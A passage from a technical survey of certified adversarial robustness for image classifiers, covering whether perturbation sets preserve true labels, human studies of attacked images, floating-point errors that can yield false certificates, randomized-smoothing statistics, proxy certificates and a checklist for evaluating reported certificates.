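Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label. If a certificate's radius is above ε*(x), the classifier gives the same label to two images with different true labels, so it is wrong on at least one of them. A certificate with a radius below ε*(x) is valid but doesn't cover larger harmless changes, on which the classifier may fail. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' ImageNet examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is a change with an ℓ2 length of 19. Random noise of the same length is imperceptible, but any ℓ2 ball around the photograph that includes all such noise also includes the pineapple image.

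ε*(x) also varies between images. Changing every colour value in a patch of k × k pixels by 0.3 has an ℓ2 length of 0.3 · √3 · k, or about 0.52k. A radius of 3, the largest in the earlier ImageNet tables, is therefore enough to repaint a patch five pixels wide. This makes no difference to a portrait of a dog, but it could erase a distant traffic light.

A better measure of distance would solve the problem only if it placed every image closer to all other images of its class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as perfect classification, because one example per class would then be enough to classify any image by its nearest example.

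### Distances between classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) provides the strongest evidence that the usual radii are safe. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from every training image to the nearest one with a different label. Half the smallest of these distances is the largest radius at which the perturbation sets of differently labeled images do not overlap.

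| Dataset | Radius in experiments | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.106 (27/255) |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.047 (12/255) |
| part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 (23/255) |

The figure for SVHN leaves out three images: a pair of duplicates with conflicting labels and one very noisy picture. The ImageNet subset also contained a few duplicates and noisy pictures.

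Yang and colleagues prove that if every two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust at radius r. This classifier picks the class nearest to the image. An image of class y is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the prediction stays the same. They conclude that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on datasets with this separation.

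This does not establish the constant-label premise. In MNIST, half the distance between classes is 0.369, yet people saw a different digit in 21 of 100 images after changes of 0.3. Those altered digits are not in the dataset, so they do not affect the distances in the table. The premise applies to every image in a perturbation set, but the distances were measured only between collected images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their samples do not determine the whole distribution.

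Images are also easily far apart in the ℓ∞ norm, because it measures only the largest difference between their pixel values. Two unrelated photographs almost always differ by more than 0.2 at some pixel, even if both show cats. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to other images in its own class.

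*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) proves that if the classes overlap, no training method can avoid some robustness error. This minimum error exceeds the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier on unperturbed images. The minimum depends on the data distribution and the perturbation set. Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so any figure for the minimum is an estimate.

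### What people see in attacked photographs

On CIFAR-10, a radius of 8/255 is less than a third of the value in the last column, but attacks at that radius can still mislead people. Bartoldson and colleagues, whose network leads RobustBench, studied the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled it. Three people and the language model GPT-4 labelled each attacked image and marked their confidence as low or high. An image counted as valid if two of the four labels were correct, or if one person was correct with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The others showed no clear object.

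On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. If they had also labelled correctly the 7,371 images on which the network withstood the attack, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. Their accuracy on the attacked images was about 25% lower than on the same images before the attack, so unclear originals explain only a minority of the mistakes. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

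All three labellers belonged to the research team, which makes the estimate weak. It could also be too low, because AutoAttack is designed to fool the network rather than change the content, and nobody labelled the other 7,371 images. If the study's result is correct, at least 7.3% of the test images have a neighbour within 8/255 that no longer shows the labelled object. These cases are far from the main obstacle to certification, because the best certified accuracy at this radius is about 40%.

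No independent group appears to have repeated the study. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports an informal demonstration with two CIFAR-100 images attacked at 8/255. Choosing from a short list of classes, most of a lecture audience mistook a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the classifier had. Fort helped to design that classifier, and two images are too few to show how often this happens. Other attacks leave the content intact. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) used an attack that puts geometric masks over photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Six people still classified more than 93% of the images correctly at every level of difficulty, with 25 images per level.

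A larger study, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), compared people with robust ImageNet classifiers directly. It used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of these classifiers labelled differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people about half the time on the pictures made with it, but this is weak evidence because exactly one classifier in each pair had to agree with any given choice. Better evidence comes from 17 robust classifiers not used to make the pictures. They agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Training a classifier to give a stable answer near each photograph evidently does not put the boundaries between classes where people put them.

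### Views that lose the object

Contrastive learning also assumes that two augmented views of an image show the same thing. According to *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2020), most methods take random crops that cover 20% to 100% of the image. This works on ImageNet because one object usually fills much of the picture. In a street scene, one crop may show a cyclist and the other a shop window. Two square crops that each cover 20% of a square image have about a 7% chance of not overlapping. *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2021) warns that training on such pairs can match the features of different objects. *Object-Aware Cropping for Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) reports better results from crops chosen to contain an object.

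Augmentation can produce a view of a small image from which no encoder can recover the class. *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2023) shows CIFAR-10 images from different classes that can all yield a purely black or purely white view.

*What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (2020) proposes that two views should share the information that the later task needs and nothing else, so that the encoder neither misses information it needs nor relies on irrelevant detail. For example, the two views can differ in colour if the task is to recognise cars, but not if it is to separate red cars from yellow ones.

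An encoder used for many tasks cannot satisfy this rule for all of them at once. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) therefore gives one encoder several outputs. Each output is insensitive to every augmentation except one, so the output sensitive to colour still separates red cars from yellow ones. Using all the outputs together worked best in the paper's tests.

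*Feature Dropout* (Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues, 2022) complicates the advice to preserve labels. Its learned augmentations alter shapes, digits or letters in an image, which destroys the label for some tasks, yet encoders trained with them often did better than those trained on expert-designed views. The researchers attribute this to occasionally removing one set of features, which keeps it from crowding out the others. Their result concerns what an encoder learns from many random views, whereas a certificate guarantees the same prediction for every view in its set. If the original label is wrong for even one of those views, a certificate for that label guarantees an error.

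Worst-case search makes the problem more severe. For a fixed view x_q, it looks for

the view x_p of the same image with the highest contrastive loss ℓ(x_p, x_q).

A view without the object has the least in common with one that shows it. In the earlier example with three other images at similarity 0.1, two matching views had a loss of 0.05. If one view shows a dog and the other only sand, their similarity may also be just 0.1, which gives a loss of log 4, or about 1.39. Any view more similar to the dog view has a lower loss, so the search for the worst-case view returns the sand. Training on this pair teaches the encoder to give sand and dogs the same features.

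*Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a search for the hardest view of an image. Because the full set of views is hard to search, it instead makes a small norm-bounded change to a fixed view, which also keeps most of the content. *Adversarial Auto-Augment with Label Preservation* (2022) searches for harder views that keep the label. Attacks on a trained classifier also need limits that preserve the content. For example, an attack that can raise brightness by the full range can turn any image plain white, leaving nothing to classify.

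### Checking the premise

People can test the premise, though no verifier can prove it. For transformations, the first step is to set a separate range for each class. A 0 can be rotated through a full circle, but a 6 should be rotated by well under 180 degrees. At test time, the predicted class can determine the range, since a certificate for a wrong prediction has no value anyway. Someone who knows the task has to set these ranges, and 1,000 classes with five transformations require 5,000 of them. A range set for a whole class will still be too wide for some images, such as those where the object is small or close to the edge.

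The next step is to have people label the hardest inputs that a search finds. An ordinary attack can find adversarial examples for images without a certificate, but certified images have none, so the search has to try to change what the image shows, for instance by moving it towards the nearest image from another class. Tramèr and colleagues' automatic version of this search took minutes per digit, and editing by hand produced far more label changes at radius 0.4. The labellers should be outsiders, see unmodified images among the altered ones and be able to answer "none of these".

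Labelling is cheap. Reznik and colleagues paid 64 people $12 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes and obtained ten judgements for each of 1,008 images. The total was roughly $256, or 25 cents per image, before platform fees, although choosing between two labels is quicker than choosing among ten. Even if none of 300 random images changes its label, the true share of images that change could still be about 1%, and a better search might find changes in the same 300.

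Where human labels change, the certified radius can be reduced for those images. A simple rule would certify each image only up to a fixed fraction of its distance to the nearest training image from another class, with the fraction chosen using the human labels. On MNIST, the fraction would have to be less than one half. The rule requires a search through the training set for every image. It also has to withstand an attacker who alters the image before the system measures the distance. The same problem arises in randomized smoothing when the noise level is set separately for each image.

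Alternatively, the classifier may abstain, and the certificate then proves only that it never gives a wrong class within the set. Abstaining suits ambiguous images, which made up 61% of the invalid ones in Bartoldson and colleagues' study. It does not help with a 6 that has become a clear 9, which the classifier should label "9". A classifier that can abstain will also leave some unclear but unperturbed images unclassified.

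The final step is to report label agreement beside certified accuracy. Label agreement is the share of tested images for which people kept the original label on every altered version. If it is lower than certified accuracy, the share of images whose certificate proves an error is at least the difference between the two. For the MNIST network with at least 93% certified accuracy at radius 0.3, label agreement is about 79% under the automatic attack, so the certificate proves an error for at least about 14% of images. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark instead, but which images become invalid depends on the network under attack, so two networks could be tested on different images. Reporting both figures on the full test set avoids this. Like empirical robust accuracy, label agreement can only fall as the search improves. At radius 0.4 on MNIST, it was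 63% with the automatic attack and 12% after editing by hand.

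## Checking a reported certificate

Human labels can show that a perturbation set is too wide. A check of a certified accuracy should also confirm that the proof applies to the program that runs, because rounding makes the computer's arithmetic differ from the real-number arithmetic in the proof.

### Rounding errors

Most networks store their values as float32 numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 in this format gives 16,777,216 again, so the order of operations matters:

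(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

A verifier that adds the same terms in a different order from the network can therefore reach a different answer. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) exploited this by building networks with very large and very small weights, and a complete verifier wrongly certified them. Tiny random changes to the weights defeated this attack, but the researchers expected others to be possible.

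Ordinary networks can also produce false certificates. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, adjusted images until a complete verifier could only just prove them robust. For these images, rounding errors were enough to create adversarial examples inside the certified set. The general fix is to account for the network's own rounding errors in the verifier's bounds.

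Randomized smoothing has a different weakness. Its proof assumes that the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily, but rounding can leave traces of the original image in the last digits. If a pixel value is 0 and the noise is about 0.1, the sum is a multiple of 2^−27. If the pixel value is 1 and the noise is about −0.9, the sum is also about 0.1, but it is always a multiple of 2^−24. Seven out of eight float32 numbers near 0.1 can arise only in the first case, so a base classifier that uses the last digits can often distinguish the two images. Voráček and Hein (2023), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, constructed a case where the certified radius is 1.26 but there is an adversarial example at distance 0.8. Their fix uses whole numbers for both the pixel values and the noise, so adding them involves no rounding. It takes about as long as ordinary smoothing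 and gives very similar radii on the classifiers they tested.

Lipschitz certificates may be safer, because the Lipschitz constants they use are usually overestimates, which leaves a margin for error. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on three image classifiers. A search found false certificates for all three, but only at ℓ2 radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the usual radii, it found no counterexample to any certified test image.

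Murray then altered the networks to make rounding errors larger. He added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and gave the output layer a bias that cancels this constant. The change has almost no effect in real arithmetic. But float32 numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so the small differences that decide the class lose most of their digits. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, the search found an image within the radius that the network classified differently. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total. A certificate that assumes real arithmetic is therefore a poor safeguard for a network from an untrusted supplier.

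Murray's repair adds two error terms to the usual Lipschitz check:

computed margin > L · ε + E_image + E_ball.

E_image bounds the rounding error at the image, and E_ball bounds it at every point within the radius. Both bounds hold for any order of addition. A second version of the check tightens both bounds by measuring the difference between float32 and float64 runs of the network on the same image. The table gives percentages of test images. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, here in 62 classes.

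| Network | Radius | Certified, real arithmetic | Certified, with rounding | Certified, rounding partly measured | Certified accuracy, real arithmetic | Certified accuracy, with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 | 95.40 | 95.17 |
| EMNIST | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 | 75.37 | 74.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 | 35.95 | 16.96 |

The drop from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR-10 comes from images that the stricter check cannot certify. These images, 27% of the total, may well be robust, so their earlier certificates were not necessarily false. The loss depends mainly on the task, since the EMNIST network has the same architecture and loses little. Bounds on rounding error grow with the length of the input vector, which is 207 times the radius on CIFAR-10 and 35 times on EMNIST.

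The stricter check takes a few milliseconds per image, but so far it covers only fully connected networks. It certified nothing when the networks ran in float16, a common format for large models.

### Sampling error and repeated tests

Randomized smoothing usually allows a failure probability α of 0.001 per image. This permits an average of about 10 false certificates in 10,000, or 0.1 percentage points of certified accuracy. Setting α = 10^−7 per image ensures that all 10,000 certificates hold together with at least 99.9% probability, and lowers the certified radii only slightly.

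The number of test images usually matters more. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, note that researchers typically test smoothing on 1% of ImageNet's validation images, which is 500. For a certified accuracy of 40% on 500 images, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √(0.4 · 0.6 / 500) = 0.043, or ±4.3 points.

Results for each image allow a more precise comparison of two methods. Suppose one method certifies 200 of the 500 images and another certifies 220. If they disagree on 80 images, with the first certifying 30 of them and the second 50, the difference is 2.2 standard errors and probably real. If they disagree on 200 images, split 90 to 110, the same difference is only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance.

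Repeating a test on the same image raises the failure probability. If someone certifies an image up to ten times with fresh noise and keeps any success, the chance of a false certificate can reach 1% instead of 0.1%. Drawing more noisy copies after a test narrowly fails causes the same problem. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) explains that the first test has already used up the allowed failure probability.

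Sequential sampling avoids this by accounting for many tests from the start. To certify a radius r, the winning class needs a share of the vote above Φ(r/σ). The program draws noisy copies one at a time and updates an interval for the true share. It stops when the whole interval lies above or below the required value. A simple version updates the interval after 1, 2, 4, 8, ... copies and allows failure probabilities of α/2, α/6, α/12, ... at these updates, which add up to α.

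In Voráček's other version, an imaginary gambler bets on the next vote, for each possible share p, at odds that would be fair if p were the true share. In a fair game, the probability that the gambler's money ever grows a thousandfold is at most 0.001, so if it does, the program can rule out p. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5 requires a share of 84%. If the classifier is right on only half the copies, about 30 copies are typically enough to rule out a share that high and stop.

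On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the betting method needed 531 copies per image on average. An earlier method by Horváth and colleagues, which tries up to four fixed sample sizes, needed 1,976. At radius 2, the betting method needed 2,130 and the earlier method 4,623. This reduction applies when a user wants a yes or no at one chosen radius. Images close to the threshold still take many copies.

*Halt Fast! Early Stopping for Certified Robustness* (Cullen, Montague and Rubinstein, 2026) adds a small model that predicts a good starting point for each image's sequential test. The paper reports similar certification performance with a twentieth of the samples traditional methods need. Part of that gain probably comes from sequential testing itself.

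### Average certified radius

Papers on smoothing often summarise a classifier by its average certified radius, in which images without a correct certificate count as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. For example, a classifier that always answers "cat" on a test set with ten equally common classes is right on 10% of the images, and noise never changes its answer. With 100,000 noisy copies per image at σ = 10, each correctly classified image gets a radius of 38, so the average is 3.8, far above that of any useful CIFAR-10 classifier in the earlier tables.

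The average radius also gives too much weight to improvements on easy images. At σ = 0.5, raising the correct class's share from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.38 to an image's radius. Raising it from 40% to 60% turns a wrong answer into a correct one but adds only 0.13. Sun and colleagues found that existing training methods raised the average while making classifiers less robust on hard images. They reached the best average on CIFAR-10 with techniques that included discarding hard images during training.

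The average also depends on the number of noisy copies. With the same classifier, an image with a unanimous vote gets a radius of 1.23 from 1,000 copies and 1.91 from 100,000. Sun and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using the metric and instead report how the base classifier's accuracy on noisy copies varies across images. For a user who knows which radius matters, certified accuracy at that radius is more directly useful.

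### What the result covers

A certificate applies to the input of the program that the verifier analysed. If an attacker can change the image before that point, each earlier processing step needs its own bound. For example, normalisation often divides pixel values by about 0.25, so a radius of 0.5 measured after this step is 0.125 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

Resizing can change the radius in either direction. Averaging blocks of 2 × 2 pixels at least halves the ℓ2 length of a change, so a radius of 1 on the small image guarantees a radius of 2 on the original. Enlarging an image by copying each pixel into a 2 × 2 block doubles the length, so the radius halves. Rounding is harder to account for. If a system rounds a resized ImageNet picture to 8-bit values, a tiny change can in principle move every value by 1/255. An ℓ2 certificate of radius 1 after rounding does not cover a change that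 large, so it may guarantee nothing about the original file. In randomized smoothing, every step after the noise is added is part of the base classifier, so the theorem covers it.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier inside it. A system that returns a prediction in the time it takes to run the network once is probably using the base classifier alone, which has no certificate.

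Certified accuracy is the share of all test images, including undecided ones, that receive correct certificates. If a classifier earns correct certificates on 400 of 1,000 images and leaves 200 undecided, its certified accuracy is 40%. Leaving out the undecided images would raise the figure to 50%. The share of images with any certificate, right or wrong, also overstates certified accuracy. For Murray's CIFAR-10 network, that share was 46.12%, while certified accuracy in real arithmetic was 35.95%.

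An abstention is not evidence that an image is not robust. To simplify the statistics, Cohen and colleagues count all votes against the winner as votes for one rival class. If "cat" gets 45% of the vote and no other class gets more than 20%, their method abstains. A bound that uses both shares would give a radius of about 0.18 at σ = 0.5.

A score on test images can also give a lower limit on accuracy for new images under attack. Mangal and colleagues prove that no attack within the radius can push accuracy on new images below the expected certified accuracy on unattacked ones. The proof assumes that every image in a perturbation set keeps its label and that the new images come from the same source as the test images. The measured score only estimates the expected one. If it is 40%, Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, gives a lower limit of 34.5% for 500 test images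 and 38.8% for 10,000, with 95% confidence. These limits hold only if the developers did not tune the classifier on the test images.

This result concerns an average, so any particular new image may still lack a certificate. Mangal and colleagues therefore distinguish a test-set score from certification at the time of use, where the system tries to certify each incoming image and can reject it or refer it to a person if certification fails. If certification succeeds, no attack within the radius can have changed the answer, but the answer may still be wrong.

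### Guarantees on average

Certifying every incoming image by a vote takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating the radius with a surrogate model instead of sampling anew for each image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the certificate with a quick test, the proxy certificate, and controls how often this test is wrong.

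1. Collect 200 to 500 unlabelled images from the expected source and run the full smoothing certificate on each.
2. Add noise to each image once and record the base classifier's confidence.
3. Find the lowest confidence threshold at which only a small share of the images pass without having a full certificate.
4. In use, approve an answer if the confidence on one noisy copy exceeds this threshold.

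The guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of future images receive approval for an answer that an attack has changed. An attacker can also try to raise the chance of approval, so the share in step 3 has to stay below a stricter limit:

Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ ).

At σ = 0.5, this limit is 2.7% for a radius of 0.14, 0.4% for 0.5 and 0.08% for 0.75. The method adds one failure to the count as a precaution, so with 500 images the lowest possible share of failures is 1/501, or 0.2%. This is above the 0.08% limit, so a radius of 0.75 would need about 1,200 calibration images. A variant that uses 20,000 noisy copies per calibration image can reach this radius with fewer images.

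The table shows results on ImageNet at σ = 0.5. Each entry gives the percentage of images certified or approved, followed by the percentage that were also classified correctly. A diffusion model denoises each input before the vision transformer classifies it.

| Base classifier | Radius | Full smoothing certificate | Proxy certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 70.06 / 56.08 | 56.11 / 48.53 |
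| ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 64.91 / 53.61 | 46.29 / 41.70 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 54.65 / 47.62 | 29.01 / 28.04 |
| vision transformer | 0.25 | 78.96 / 55.23 | 58.56 / 46.96 |
| vision transformer | 0.5 | 68.44 / 51.60 | 37.54 / 34.04 |

For the ResNet-50, the full certificate takes 2,000 network runs per image. The proxy takes one run, plus 50 to choose the label by a vote, which makes it 39 times faster. The system can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy does not approve an image. At radius 0.14, this raises the share of images approved to 72.35% but takes 829 runs per image on average, which is only 2.4 times faster than running the full certificate on every image.

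This guarantee is much weaker than a separate one for each image. Among 10,000 images, it allows 500 false approvals on average, compared with about 10 for ordinary smoothing. If the proxy approves 56% of all images, up to 9% of its approvals could be false. These errors could also be concentrated in certain kinds of image, since the guarantee would hold even if every image from 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes were falsely approved. The guarantee fails if the incoming images no longer resemble the calibration images. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses that tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate.

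### Are norm-ball certificates worth having?

A common objection is that real attackers need not stay inside a small ball. Mangal and colleagues reply that resistance to tiny changes is a minimum requirement, and that a formal proof needs a precisely defined set. A second network could judge whether two images look alike, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. They add that certificates for other changes, such as rotation and brightness, build on the same methods. This is a good argument for the research but a weaker one for relying on a particular certificate, because small norm balls don't cover the printed spectacle frames, T-shirts and stickers on stop signs that they list among the security threats.

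Certified networks also lose accuracy on ordinary images. Mangal and colleagues argue that this loss is not inevitable, because a perfectly accurate classifier with a small enough Lipschitz constant exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. Nobody yet knows how to train such a classifier for ImageNet, and the largest LipNeXt network misclassifies 43% of unperturbed images at a radius of 36/255.

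In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" can create security risks by raising users' expectations. Certifying each image in use would show the limits of the guarantee, but only if most ordinary images pass. Murray's CIFAR-10 network fails the check on 54% of unattacked test images even in real arithmetic, so a failed check is almost no evidence of an attack. On MNIST, only about 4% fail, few enough for a person to review.

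It is also unclear how much a robust classifier improves the system around it. Mangal and colleagues cite studies of camera-guided systems in which more accurate vision networks led to stronger safety proofs, and networks tended to be more accurate on images where they were robust. This is only indirect evidence that certificates make such systems safer. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that certified defences are not widely used, and Cullen and colleagues call for work to make them practical. The two groups disagree more about how much confidence the methods deserve than about their present state. A norm-ball certificate is most useful when an attacker can edit pixels but needs the changes to go unnoticed, and when the operator has a practical way to handle images that fail the check.

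### Checklist

- Find out which number format the network runs in and whether the proof includes rounding. This is essential if someone else supplied the weights.
- Convert the radius to pixel values from 0 to 1, at the point where an attacker could change the image.
- Recalculate the score as correct, certified answers divided by all test images, with abstentions and timeouts counted as failures.
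- Work out the margin of error from the number of test images, and ask whether the developers tuned on them.
- For smoothing, ask for α, the number of noisy copies and the rule for stopping. Confirm that the deployed system takes the vote.
- Compare certified accuracies at the radius that matters, not average certified radii.
- Check whether the guarantee holds for each image or only on average.
- Ask whether people have looked at altered images from the perturbation set and still gave them the original labels.
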